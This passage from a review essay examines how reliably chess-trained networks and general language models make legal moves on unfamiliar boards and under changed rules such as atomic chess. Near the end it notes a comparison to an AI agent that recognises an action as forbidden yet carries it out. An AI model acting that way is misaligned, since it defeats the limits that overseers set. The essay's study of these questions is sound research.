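This almost exactly matches the 10.7 percent that the random opponent achieved, but only by coincidence. The model made only about 25 moves per game on average against that opponent, and the formula predicts errors in 3.7 percent of games of that length. Balogh and Jelasity attribute 4.9 percentage points of the 10.7 to illegal moves, and the rest has other causes, discussed below. In games with familiar openings, the model therefore makes illegal moves against a random opponent only slightly more often than the average rate predicts.

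The average error rate already disproves soundness, which allows no exceptions. The 10,000 unseen test games contain roughly 700,000 moves, so an error rate of 0.15 percent means about 1,000 illegal moves. For this model, the attacks are mainly useful for showing how easily an opponent can provoke errors and what kinds of position cause them.

A program that searches for errors should find them far more often than the average error rate suggests, even if they are rare and scattered. With about 30 legal moves per turn, it examines around 750 positions in a 25-turn game. If each position had an independent 0.15 percent chance of producing an illegal reply, the program would find at least one in 68 percent of games. The original version of the strongest opponent made the Lichess model err in about 38.5 percent of games that started from training openings, and the variant in the table did so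 in 48.1 percent.

This calculation is rough. The model's errors are unlikely to be independent, because neighbouring positions resemble each other. The program can also miss an error, because it searches for a high probability on illegal moves rather than an illegal first choice. But the calculation shows that a high success rate for the attack is not by itself evidence of a large gap in the model's knowledge.

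Balogh and Jelasity argue that the search finds gaps and not just one-off errors. They designed it for models that always take the most probable move, but it still worked when the models chose at random among their four most probable options at each step. This is good evidence for several of their models but weak evidence for the Lichess one. With random choice, the search produced an error in 65.4 percent of the Lichess model's games, compared with 62.3 percent when the model in effect played both sides.

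### The Lichess model after random openings

The Lichess model was the hardest to attack. It concentrates its probability on a few good moves, which keeps its games close to those in the training data. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this was why it was hard to attack, and that knowing the rules had little to do with it. To test this, they replaced the ten training moves with 20, 40 or 60 random legal moves. The table gives the percentage of games in which the Lichess model then made an error.

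| Opponent | Training opening | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest search | about 38.5 | 66.7 | 78.5 | 86.4 |
| Random moves | 10.7 | 24.4 | 36.0 | 49.5 |
| Model's least likely moves | about 6.5 | 16.5 | 27.0 | 37.4 |
| Model's most likely moves | 28.7 | 20.3 | 24.4 | 35.1 |

The random opponent provides the clearest evidence. It does not look for errors, so the increase from 10.7 to 49.5 percent must come from the positions themselves.

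The change is less dramatic per move. If the model made 25 moves in each game, an error in 49.5 percent of games would mean an error rate of 2.7 percent per move, up from 0.45 percent after a training opening. Games after a random opening may well last longer, since models that imitate people play worse in them. If the model made 45 moves, the most it could make before the game reached move 150, the rate would be 1.5 percent. On either assumption, the model makes errors several times as often in unfamiliar games but still outputs a legal move at least 97 percent of the time.

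The same conversion gives an error rate of 4 to 8 percent per move for the strongest search. Even when the opponent starts from an opening unlike anything in the training data and on every turn picks, from about 30 moves, the one most likely to cause an error, the model replies with a legal move more than nine times out of ten.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude from these results that the model "does not capture the true abstract transition rules". This follows only if the errors they count come from the model having learned incorrectly how the pieces may move, but at least three other causes contribute.

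### Wrongly predicted endings

A model can also fail in these tests by predicting the end of the game when the rules do not end it. Balogh and Jelasity mark the end of every training game with a special symbol. In 70 percent of the Lichess games, that symbol appears without checkmate or any other ending that the rules impose, usually because a player resigned after a blunder. The Laws of Chess allow a player to resign at any time. A model that outputs the symbol in a losing position is reproducing a legal choice that is common in its training data, so this should probably not count against its knowledge of the rules.

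The Lichess model failed in 28.7 percent of games against its own most likely moves, although that should be the easiest opponent. Wrong endings account for 21.2 percentage points of this and illegal moves for only 3.0. Wrong endings probably also explain much of the 42.7 percent failure rate without any opponent. After 20 random moves, the failure rate against the model's own moves fell to 20.3 percent, perhaps because fewer positions were ones in which people typically resign.

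Resignations cannot explain all of the wrong endings. The strongest search made the model trained on 10 million random games predict a wrong ending in 50.2 percent of games and an illegal move in 44.5 percent. Those training games end only when the rules end them, so the wrong endings are real mistakes and not something the model copied from its training data.

If only illegal moves are counted, the search succeeded against this model in 44.5 percent of games, not far above its total of about 38.5 percent against the Lichess model. Much of the apparent advantage of training on human games therefore disappears.

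Balogh and Jelasity report that illegal moves make up the vast majority of successful attacks in nearly all cases. The strongest search against the Lichess model is not among the few exceptions they name, so removing the wrong endings would lower the 38.5 percent figure, but not by much. They give no such breakdown for the games with random openings.

### Games that run past the training length

Many of the models also fail abruptly once a game passes 150 moves, the maximum length in their training data. The clearest case is the model trained on the Lichess positions with all legal moves as targets. Its moves in unseen games were legal 99.98 percent of the time, and at that rate it should err in only about 1.5 percent of games in which it makes 75 moves. Against the random opponent, it failed in 91.4 percent of games, which lasted 132 moves on average after the ten opening moves, so most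 of them must have stayed free of errors until close to the 150-move limit.

Illegal moves account for only 15.1 percentage points of these failures, and wrong endings for 1.6. The rest may be outputs that do not form a move, such as "e8q", which Balogh and Jelasity list as a separate type of error.

They call the length failure alarming and infer that the models do not use an abstract representation of the board that is independent of the game's length. A simpler explanation lies in the models' design, which follows GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-2 learns a separate list of numbers for each place in the input and adds it to the symbol at that place. Training never adjusted the numbers for places beyond the longest training game, so even a network with a perfect procedure for finding legal moves would receive meaningless input there and could fail just as suddenly.

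Results from another 24 models support this explanation. These models use the design of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, which encodes places in the sequence by a fixed rotation and so does not need separately learned numbers. Some of them kept playing legal moves beyond move 150, and Balogh and Jelasity suspect that the encoding is why. The LLaMA models were otherwise less reliable than the GPT-2 models. With training openings, the strongest search made the LLaMA model trained on Lichess games err in 65.9 percent of games, compared with about 38.5 percent for its GPT-2 counterpart.

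Game length also complicates the results after random openings. The Lichess training games last 70 moves on average, with a standard deviation of 27. A game that begins with 60 random moves soon reaches a length that relatively few training games reached, and after another 90 moves it passes the limit. Some of the increase from 38.5 to 86.4 percent may therefore be due to the positions coming later in the game rather than being more unusual.

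### Lost pieces and missing rules

A move-list model that has learned every rule will still make illegal moves if it loses track of a piece. In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) measured this kind of error separately by training networks on 10 million Lichess games to output the complete position after every move, including castling rights and move counters. The networks receive only legal moves and never choose one, so their errors come entirely from tracking.

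Walker and Lyons also separated the effect of unfamiliar play from that of game length by testing the networks on random games, both at full length and cut to the lengths of human games. The table gives the range of results for their largest networks, which span four designs and have 35 to 43 million parameters.

| Test games | Average length (moves) | Positions with every detail correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
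| Human games | 69 | 99.95–99.99 |
| Random games cut to the same lengths | 69 | 96.60–99.03 |
| Random games at full length | 328 | 61.19–81.13 |

Unfamiliar play alone raised the error rate from at most 0.05 percent to between 1 and 3.4 percent, and longer games raised it much further. Every move code in the random games also occurs in the training data, so the networks had trouble applying known moves to unfamiliar boards, not with the moves themselves.

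An error rate of 1 to 3.4 percent is similar to the 1.5 to 2.7 percent of illegal moves estimated above for the Lichess model after 60 random moves, but the two are only loosely comparable. Some tracking errors affect only the move counters, and even when a piece is misplaced, the chosen move is often still legal. However, the Lichess model may lose track of pieces more often, because it had to learn to track the board from moves alone, while Walker and Lyons trained their networks on the correct positions. Tracking errors could plausibly account for a large share of the Lichess model's illegal moves.

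Balogh and Jelasity sorted the errors in their experiments by type. When a model tries to move from an empty square or move an opponent's piece, it has clearly lost track of the board. But the most common errors include choosing a piece that has no legal move and making impossible moves, such as jumping over another piece. A model could make these errors because it has lost track of a piece or because it has not learned a rule. They made up a larger share of the errors provoked by the strongest search than of those provoked by the weaker opponents.

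Models trained with ordinary next-move prediction on large sets of human or engine games made most of their rule-related errors with pawns. Whether a pawn move is legal depends closely on what stands on its destination square, so a mistake about that one square can easily make the move illegal. The errors are consistent with a failure to track the board, but also with a poorly learned rule for pawns.

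How often a model makes an error when the position allows it would be more informative than that error's share of all errors. A model that lacked the rule about pins would move pinned pieces about as readily as any others, while one that had the rule but sometimes lost track of the pinning piece would do so rarely, and more often late in the game. Error counts from the attacks cannot distinguish these cases, because the opponent chooses the positions. As Balogh and Jelasity point out, a type of error may be rare in their tests only because other errors are easier to provoke.

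A model that makes one illegal move is not sound, but it may still contain a mostly correct procedure for finding legal moves, just as a player who overlooks a pin once in a hundred games may still know the rule about pins. The attacks rule out perfect knowledge of the rules combined with perfect tracking of the board. The errors could come from a nearly correct procedure applied to an incorrectly tracked board, or from a large collection of local patterns that works less well on unfamiliar boards.

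A control from Vafa and colleagues' taxi experiment could help decide between these. They reconstructed the street map implied by their network's routes and found streets running in physically impossible directions. To check whether occasional slips could produce such a map, they randomly corrupted correct routes as often as the network made errors. The map from the corrupted routes was much closer to the real one, so random slips could not explain the network's errors.

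The equivalent for chess would be a program that follows the rules exactly but sometimes misplaces a piece in its record of the board. A tester could adjust how often this happens until the program makes illegal moves as often as the model, then compare which rules each breaks and in which positions. If the model broke the rule about pins far more often than the program did, misplaced pieces alone would not explain its errors. The test would not require training new models, since Hugging Face's *chess-models* page offers all 48 of Balogh and Jelasity's networks for download.

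## General-purpose language models on unfamiliar positions

Researchers who train a chess network themselves can search its training data for a test position. Developers of general-purpose language models such as GPT-5 keep the training text secret, so researchers have to estimate how unfamiliar a position is. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, points out that public text contains plenty of opening theory, annotated games and chess instruction. Unlike Chess-GPT, these models have therefore almost certainly trained on written explanations of the rules. It is uncertain whether they can apply the rules to a position they have not seen.

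OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, released in September 2023, plays chess surprisingly well. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) gave it the moves of a game in PGN, with a header naming Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, and had it predict the next move. It made no illegal moves in a few dozen games in positions that had never occurred online, which totaled at least a few thousand moves. GPT-4 could not finish a full game against Carlini without making several illegal moves.

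Those positions were new, but they arose from fairly normal play. To test the model on stranger games, Carlini took puzzles from Lichess games and used a program to find other legal games that reached the same boards through absurd moves, such as giving away a queen. The model solved only about half as many puzzles after these histories. Carlini suggests that it either inferred that the players were weak, as Karvonen later argued for Chess-GPT, or failed to track the board. Carlini scored illegal and bad moves alike as failures. Counting illegal moves separately could have helped decide between these explanations, since imitating weak players does not produce illegal moves.

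### The newest models

Several tests published in the second half of 2026 cover more recent models, mostly in ordinary games. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the Kaggle competition mentioned earlier, in which each pair of 11 models chosen in February 2026 played 40 games. On every turn, the model received the FEN string and all previous moves, but no list of legal moves. After an illegal or badly formatted answer, it could try again up to three times.

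The strongest model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, and GPT-5.2 typically needed fewer than one. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 consistently needed more than five and often more than ten. If a model makes 40 moves in a game, 0.2 retries is about one invalid answer in 200, and five retries is one in nine.

In games with many retries, only 10 to 20 percent of the retries came in the first half. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute this partly to memorised openings. But later positions also contain more checks, especially for a weak model that is already losing, and they found that failing to deal with a check was a frequent error. The models also needed more retries against stronger opponents, which fits both explanations.

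Scores for some later models come second-hand, from a summary of the leaderboard *ChessBench* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude wrote in July 2026. The leaderboard has the same name as Ruoss and colleagues' dataset. Its score is the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games without an illegal move. GPT-5.4 scored 0.915, GPT-5.5 scored 0.890 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.764. If errors were independent and each game contained 40 of the model's moves, the legal-move rate would be about 99.8 percent for GPT-5.4 and about 99.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.

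The newest model in any of these tests is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) tested it on 12 problems in retrograde analysis, which means working out how a given position arose. Some require a complete game of an exact length, and others require the only possible last moves. Astra answered correctly in 2 of 24 attempts without tools and in 6 of 24 when it could run code.

In one of its failures, Astra applied the king-safety rule to the position before a move instead of the one after it. Black's king had come from b8 by capturing a bishop on b7, but Astra ruled this out because White's queen attacked b8. A king may start its turn in check as long as the move ends the check, as this capture did.

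This does not show that Astra would leave its king in check during a game. Pricope selected most of the problems partly because Astra had failed them, and proving something about past moves is much harder than finding one legal move. On another problem, Astra twice produced a legal game that reached the required position, but in 47 half-moves instead of 45. Running code may have helped it check the moves. Astra also plays much better than its predecessors. Its ChessBench rating in October 2026 was 1,531 or 1,745, depending on how much it reasoned, compared with 1,149 for the best model in July.

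None of these tests measures how often the newest models make illegal moves in unfamiliar positions. The most direct evidence comes from Pleiss and colleagues, but the most recent model they tested is Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Their results may not hold for later models such as GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Three sets of 500 positions

Pleiss and colleagues built three sets of positions that they expected to be progressively less familiar. For the first set, a program searched outward from the starting position and kept the first 500 positions it found that occurred in at least 1,000 games in the Lichess Masters database. These positions therefore all come from well-known openings, and hardly any pieces have been captured.

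The second set consists of positions after ten random legal moves by each side, and the third of boards with randomly placed pieces. For the third set, the program chose a pawn about 36 percent of the time, whereas pawns make up 53 percent of the pieces other than kings in a normal chess set. This left more open lines. The program allowed at most one queen per side and discarded positions where the game was already over.

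The prompt gave each position as a FEN string and asked for the strongest move in both UCI and standard notation (the kind used in PGN), with a reason of at most three sentences. It warned that an illegal move would count as a failure. The models did not have to track the pieces through a game, but they could still misread the FEN string.

Pleiss and colleagues collected the GPT answers in September and October 2025 and the other models' answers in March 2026. They ran every model with as little step-by-step reasoning as its settings allowed, except for one version of GPT-5. The table gives the percentage of moves that were illegal.

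| Model | Familiar openings | After random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |

The GPT figures come from answers in UCI notation and the Gemini and Claude figures from answers in standard notation, so small differences between companies mean little. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's illegal-move rate over all three sets was 29.7 percent in UCI and 33.8 percent in standard notation. This may be because the scoring program counted ambiguous moves as illegal, such as Ne2 when two knights could go there. Some of Gemini's and Claude's errors may therefore be notation mistakes.

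Despite the high error rates, the results on random boards are strong evidence against a lookup table. These boards have about 20 legal moves on average, so only about five of 500 random UCI moves would be legal. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning made 175 legal moves out of 500. But its error rate was more than 20 times as high as in familiar openings, where the same rules apply.

Pleiss and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a neural network with search. It made no illegal moves in any set, but this is no evidence that its network has learned the rules. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* explains that conventional chess software represents the board and the rules explicitly. Leela's software generates the legal moves, and its network only helps choose among them. Leela is still a useful comparison for move quality. Its average centipawn loss was at most 54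 in any set, so even the strange boards contained good moves that a strong program could find quickly.

### How much of the effect comes from checks

Random placement produces far more checks than normal play. The side to move was in check in 270 of the 500 random placements (54 percent), compared with 17 of the positions after random moves (3.4 percent) and two of the familiar openings (0.4 percent).

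The familiar openings barely test whether a model can respond to a check, because a model that ignored every check could still play legally in more than 99 percent of them. The random placements often put the model in check, and GPT-3.5 broke the rules in 99.3 percent of the positions where it was in check.

Positions with a check accounted for 57 to 97 percent of the illegal moves on random placements. The highest share was for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, which made an illegal move in 21.9 percent of the random placements with a check (about 59 of 270) and 0.9 percent of those without one (two of 230). It made no illegal moves in positions reached by random moves, 483 of which had no check. If its true error rate without a check was the same in both sets, both errors would fall among the random placements by chance about one time in ten. So there is little evidence that unfamiliar boards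 without a check cause this model to break the rules.

However, it handled checks worse on random placements than after random moves, where it made legal moves in all 17 positions with a check. If it had been as unreliable there as on random placements, the chance of this would have been only about 1.5 percent (0.781¹⁷). The unfamiliar boards may have made the checks harder to notice, or the checks themselves may have been harder. For example, random placement may produce more double checks, where two pieces attack the king at once and only a king move is legal.

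Checks explain less of the decline for models that answer with little or no reasoning. In positions without a check, GPT-4o's illegal-move rate rose 19 percentage points, from 32.7 percent after random moves to 51.7 percent on random placements. The rise was at least 35 points when positions with a check are included. Every model's rate rose in positions without a check, though sometimes only slightly.

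Checks are a confound when testing whether unfamiliarity causes illegal moves, because the familiarity of the position and the presence of checks change together. But a model that ignores a check has still failed to apply the rules, because the king-safety rule applies in every position.

Not all of the errors involve king safety. In the earlier example, where GPT-3.5 tried to promote a pawn on b7 while in check, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning also left the king in check, playing a knight capture instead. GPT-4o answered b7g7, which would move the pawn five squares sideways. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning responded to the check with a legal move, but a very bad one that lost White's advantage.

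### Unfamiliar text and unfinished answers

The models may also have trouble reading unfamiliar positions. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, and common strings tend to form fewer, longer tokens than rare ones. A model may receive the FEN string of a normal opening as a few familiar tokens, and that of a random placement as many short tokens that it has rarely seen in that order.

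Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it another form of the same weakness. They argue that a system with a robust command of the rules should be able to work through the FEN string character by character. Their argument is reasonable if the question is whether a model can reliably make legal moves from a FEN string, but it is less convincing about what the model has learned, because someone who misreads a diagram may still know the rules.

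The tests described the board only in FEN, not in other ways such as a list of pieces and their squares. But GPT-5's results with moderate reasoning suggest that it can read unusual FEN strings when it has enough time. If it often misread them, it would probably have made more than two illegal moves in the 230 random placements without a check.

In another experiment, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) asked models to evaluate 500 FEN strings that describe illegal positions. Depending on the model, 44.2 to 96.0 percent were rejected. To reject a position, a model has to read the string correctly, notice the violation and decide not to give an evaluation. A low rejection rate could come from a failure at any of these steps, so it is weak evidence of whether the model would make legal moves.

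A limit on answer length also affected Claude's results. Pleiss and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens, more than enough for a move and three sentences, but Claude often ignored the requested format and began to reason in ordinary text. The limit cut off 200 of its answers on random placements (40 percent), and nearly all of these counted as illegal because they contained no legal move. Excluding the unfinished answers lowers Claude's illegal-move rate from 72.0 percent to 54.3 percent.

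Neither figure is a good estimate of how Claude would have done without the limit, because it may have reasoned at length mainly in difficult positions. But the finished answers alone include about 163 illegal moves, so its illegal-move rate would have been at least 32.6 percent (163 in 500) even if every unfinished answer had ended in a legal move. That is still almost twice its rate after random moves, where the limit affected only one answer.

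The decline between the first two sets is the most secure finding. Only 17 positions in the second set contain a check, so failing all of them would raise a model's illegal-move rate by just 3.4 percentage points. The rate actually rose by 8 points for Gemini, about 15 for Claude and 18 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Unfinished answers cannot explain these increases either, although difficulty reading the FEN strings might contribute.

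General-purpose language models seem to rely partly on regularities of normal positions when they answer almost immediately. This would be expected if they use local patterns or a procedure that often misreads unusual boards, but not if they have a model of the rules that works equally well on every position.

### What step-by-step reasoning changes

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before answering. With moderate instead of minimal reasoning, GPT-5's illegal moves fell from 105 to none in positions after random moves, and from 325 to 62 on random placements. The model used more tokens on less familiar boards, averaging about 3,400 in familiar openings, 11,800 after random moves and 17,000 on random placements.

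Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. They base this on average centipawn loss, counting an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. Moderate reasoning reduced this loss by 77 percent in familiar openings, 85 percent after random moves and 65 percent on random placements. They then divided each reduction by the number of tokens, which gives 22.5 percent per thousand tokens in familiar openings but only 3.8 percent on random placements.

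This measure cannot support their conclusion. A loss cannot fall by more than 100 percent, so a problem that takes more steps will tend to have a lower gain per token even if the reasoning works perfectly. If GPT-5 had eliminated its entire loss on random placements with the same 17,000 tokens, its gain would have been 5.9 percent per thousand tokens, still far below the 22.5 percent in familiar openings. One would also expect more steps on a strange board from a player who cannot rely on memory and has to work through the rules.

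The results on legality point the other way. Reasoning eliminated 81 percent of the illegal moves on random placements, where memorised positions should help least. However, 12.4 percent of moves were still illegal, which is too many for a reliable procedure. Checking whether a move is legal takes a limited number of steps, and 17,000 tokens should be ample. Pleiss and colleagues did not test a higher reasoning setting or analyse the reasoning, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 overlooked an attacking piece, misread its square or made some other mistake.

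Reasoning also makes it harder to tell what the network itself has learned. A model that writes out the squares attacked by each piece may be applying the rules step by step in text, without being able to identify the legal moves in a single pass. GPT-5 could have learned this procedure and still rely on local patterns when it has to answer immediately. The large difference between its two settings is consistent with this.

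There is only weak support for the conclusion that progress on unfamiliar positions is slowing. In standard notation, the illegal-move rate over all three sets of positions fell from 74.7 percent for GPT-3.5 to 41.5 percent for GPT-4o and 33.8 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the GPT-5 figure leaves out most of the benefit of reasoning, which brought its rate down to about 4 percent.

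*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin et al., 2025) also found a clear difference between reasoning models and others. The models played full games against an opponent that chose legal moves at random, and many still failed to complete them. According to the *LLM Chess* leaderboard, illegal moves and invalid commands were a common cause of defeat in 2024, but the better reasoning models of 2025 largely avoided them. The models could request a list of legal moves at any time, so these results mainly measure whether they can follow instructions and give little evidence of whether they can work out the legal moves themselves.

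More reasoning does not guarantee good play under unfamiliar conditions. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning lost an average of 186 centipawns per legal move on random placements, compared with 9 in familiar openings. Co and Konuganti likewise found in *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs* that extra reasoning narrowed but did not close the gap between ordinary chess and a variant with a changed capture rule.

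### How people do on strange boards

Chase and Simon's memory experiments showed that people also have more trouble with unusual positions. If human players also made more illegal moves in these positions, the models' decline would not show that the models had failed to learn the rules.

Pleiss and colleagues accept this objection about the quality of moves but not about their legality. They expect a person who knows the rules to play more slowly on a strange board, but not to break the rules more often.

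They cite as evidence a 2023 study by Reingold and Sheridan, in which experts and novices detected checks on boards that showed the pieces either as the usual symbols or as letters. The letters slowed both groups, but error rates stayed below 1 percent. This supports the distinction between speed and accuracy, but the task was much simpler than finding a legal move on a full board. It also changed how the pieces looked rather than how they were arranged. Nobody has yet given human players the positions that Pleiss and colleagues used.

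Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) includes a human comparison, though it measures the quality of moves. Its 100 positions come from games that began with six random moves by each side and continued with Stockfish playing at varying strength. Each position has one best move and appears in no other source. Five players, most rated between 1,700 and 2,400, each tried 20 of the puzzles. They found the best move in 40 to 75 percent of them, and the four who reported their times averaged between two and seven minutes per puzzle.

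When Epoch AI published the benchmark in December 2025, no leading model had reached 40 percent. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 64 percent, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). That score is higher than those of three of the five players, although their puzzles were slightly harder than average. Because the best move is always legal, at least 64 percent of the model's answers were legal. However, the benchmark does not separate illegal moves from other wrong answers.

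A fair comparison of how often models and people make illegal moves would also have to match the conditions. To match a model with minimal reasoning, a person would have to read a FEN string and name a move almost at once, without setting up a board. Even strong players would probably make some illegal moves that way, so GPT-5's 65 percent error rate with minimal reasoning may be due as much to haste as to not knowing the rules. Moderate reasoning is more like giving a player several minutes and a sheet of paper. It would be very unusual for an experienced player to make an illegal move in one out of eight unfamiliar positions under those conditions.

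## Changing the rules instead of the position

The tests so far either kept the rules of ordinary chess or changed the game without telling the model. For example, Mészáros and colleagues gave their model only the board in Chess960 and Horde. Another kind of test keeps the usual board and pieces, states a new rule in the prompt and checks whether the model applies it. These tests use general-purpose language models, because networks like Chess-GPT read only chess moves and cannot take a new rule as input.

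### Knowing a rule and being able to revise it

In the notation used earlier, the rules are a function W that takes a game and returns the legal moves. An unusual position gives W a new input, while a new rule replaces W with a different function, which the model has to construct from a few sentences. The model must work out which parts of its usual procedure the rule affects, change those and keep the rest. It must also apply the change to every move it considers, including the opponent's replies.

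A model could know the rules of ordinary chess perfectly and still fail to apply a new one. Stockfish never makes an illegal move, but nobody can teach it a new rule by describing it in words. Programmers had to change its code to produce Fairy-Stockfish, which plays variants. A neural network may hold the rules in a similarly fixed form, because a prompt does not change the weights where training stored them. A model's failure to apply a new rule is therefore weak evidence that it has not learned the ordinary ones.

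Success would mainly show that the model can follow a rule it has just read. As with GPT-5 on unfamiliar boards, success through step-by-step reasoning would not show what the model relies on when it answers immediately.

### Knights and bishops swapped

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested four language models on 11 tasks, each in its usual form and in a "counterfactual" form with one condition changed. For example, the models added numbers in base 9 instead of base 10. If both forms are equally hard, a model with a general procedure should do about equally well on them. A large drop on the counterfactual form suggests that the model's procedure depends on the usual conditions.

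In the chess task, the models judged whether an opening of two moves by each side was legal. In the changed version, the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. In one opening, after 1. e4 e6, White moves the piece on f1 to e2 and Black moves the piece on f8 to c5. Both moves are legal for bishops, which normally start on those squares, but not for knights.

Each version had 400 openings, half of them legal, so guessing would score 50 percent. To check that the models had understood the change, Wu and colleagues also asked them where the knights and bishops started. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt told the models to think step by step.

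| Model | Ordinary chess | Swapped pieces | Starting squares after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.2 | 48.9 | 93.3 |
| Claude 1.3 | 60.2 | 50.4 | 100.0 |
| PaLM-2 | 48.5 | 51.2 | 23.3 |

Only GPT-4's result is very informative, since the other models were not far above chance even in ordinary chess. GPT-4 understood the swap well enough to say where the pieces started, but its score of 53.6 percent on 400 questions is within the range expected from guessing.

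The swap is a mild change, since every piece still moves as usual and the resulting arrangement is one of the 960 starting positions in Chess960. GPT-4's failure therefore suggests that it judged ordinary openings partly by familiar combinations of pieces and squares, such as a bishop on c5 or a knight on f3. It could also have lost track of the changed board over the four moves, since the prompt contained no diagram or FEN string.

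These scores are out of date. The GPT-4 version tested dates from March 2023, and the models described in the previous section make far fewer illegal moves.

Testing a model with a single instruction can underestimate its ability, as another of Wu and colleagues' results shows. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers in base 9 correctly 38.6 percent of the time without examples, but 88.4 percent after 16 worked examples. The examples did not change its weights, so it must already have been able to do most of these sums. Wu and colleagues suggest that people can likewise adapt to new conditions but may need extra time to do so. They did not try worked examples on the chess task.

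### A capture that wins in one game and loses in the other

Atomic chess changes the rules much more. According to Lichess' *Atomic*, every capture causes an explosion that removes the captured piece, the capturing piece and any pieces other than pawns within one square. A player who blows up the enemy king wins immediately, even while in check. Players may not blow up their own king, so kings cannot capture.

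The following position shows how this can reverse the value of a move. White is to play.

`6k1/b4ppp/2q5/4N3/8/8/5PPP/4R1K1 w - - 0 1`

White has a king on g1, a rook on e1, a knight on e5 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a queen on c6, a bishop on a7 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7.

In ordinary chess, White should capture the queen with the knight. This leaves White with a rook and knight against a bishop, and threatens checkmate with the rook on e8. If Black's bishop captures the pawn on f2 with check, White's king takes the bishop.

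In atomic chess, capturing the queen loses. The explosion on c6 removes only the queen and the knight, since the surrounding squares are empty. Black's bishop then captures on f2, and the explosion destroys the rook on e1 and the king on g1. White should instead capture the pawn on f7 with the knight, which blows up the king on g8 and wins at once. In ordinary chess, that move would be a blunder, because Black's king could take the knight and Black would keep the queen.

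White has the same 22 legal moves in both games, so checking whether a model's move is legal in this position could not show which game it was playing. In other positions the legal moves differ. For example, if White has a king on g1 and a rook on f1, and an undefended black knight lands on f2, either white piece may capture it in ordinary chess, but neither may in atomic chess, because the king cannot capture and the rook's capture would blow up White's own king.

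### Choosing positions where the two games conflict

In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 200 positions from Lichess, half from ordinary games and half from atomic games. They chose positions where the best move in ordinary chess is a severe blunder in atomic chess, as in the example above. Each model played the same positions under both sets of rules.

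Co and Konuganti, in *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, call this conflict "variant divergence". They can make the test harder or easier by changing how much divergence they require. If the same move is best in both games, a model that ignores the explosions will still look as if it understands them, so most positions may be of little use. Suppose that one position in 20 is divergent, and that ignoring the explosions lowers the winning chance by 60 percentage points there and has no effect elsewhere. The average loss would rise by only three points, which ordinary mistakes could easily hide. Co and Konuganti found that the difference between the two games was hidden when they did not filter the positions.

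Using the same positions for both games also avoids a problem with the tests in the previous section, where unfamiliar boards differed from familiar ones in other ways, such as the number of checks. Since the board is identical, neither its strangeness nor its FEN string can by itself explain a difference in the model's results between the two games.

The models did much worse in atomic chess than in ordinary chess. Their average loss in winning chances, compared with the best move, was 2.1 to 4.6 times as large. More reasoning narrowed this gap but did not close it. Both models predate GPT-6 Astra, so the gap may be different for newer models.

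The ratio does not show how badly the models played. A rise from 2 points to 9.2 and a rise from 10 points to 46 would both give a ratio of 4.6, but only the second would mean that the models often threw away games. The ratio also comes from positions chosen to be misleading, so it measures something close to the worst case.

Co and Konuganti present these results in four papers with different emphases. The papers test the same two models and report the same range of ratios, so they are better treated as one piece of evidence than as four independent ones.

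### Did the models know the new rule?

Co and Konuganti, in *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess*, put the rule verbatim in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's request, so a missing rule cannot explain the models' failures. Performance collapsed in a control experiment that left the rule out. A model that ignored the rule would have played equally badly with and without it, so both the rule and ordinary chess habits must have influenced the models' moves.

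The models also apply the rule correctly in some of their written reasoning. In an error that Co and Konuganti call "unpropagated refutation", a model works out that an explosion makes a move bad, then plays it anyway. In the example position, a model making this error would notice that capturing the queen lets Black blow up the king on g1, and still capture the queen. Co and Konuganti say this was the most common way the models failed to combine the new rule with the rest of the game. They compare it to an AI agent that recognises an action as forbidden and carries it out.

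This is good evidence that a model can work out a rule's consequences without using them to choose its move. In some of these cases, though, the model may have played a losing move because it had concluded that every alternative lost too. The positions do contain a much better move, but the model may not have found it. If the reasoning shows that the model rejected its alternatives as equally bad, the cause was poor search. If it dropped the refutation without comment, habit is a better explanation. Even then, a model's written reasoning is not a complete record of the computation that produced its move.

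Co and Konuganti measured move quality by the loss in winning chances, which does not show how often a model breaks the new rules. A model that loses heavily on this measure might be making only legal atomic moves, or it might often be trying to capture with its king. A test of legality would measure rule knowledge more directly. It could use positions where some moves, such as the captures on f2 described above, are legal in only one of the two games.

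### Poor strategy or habit

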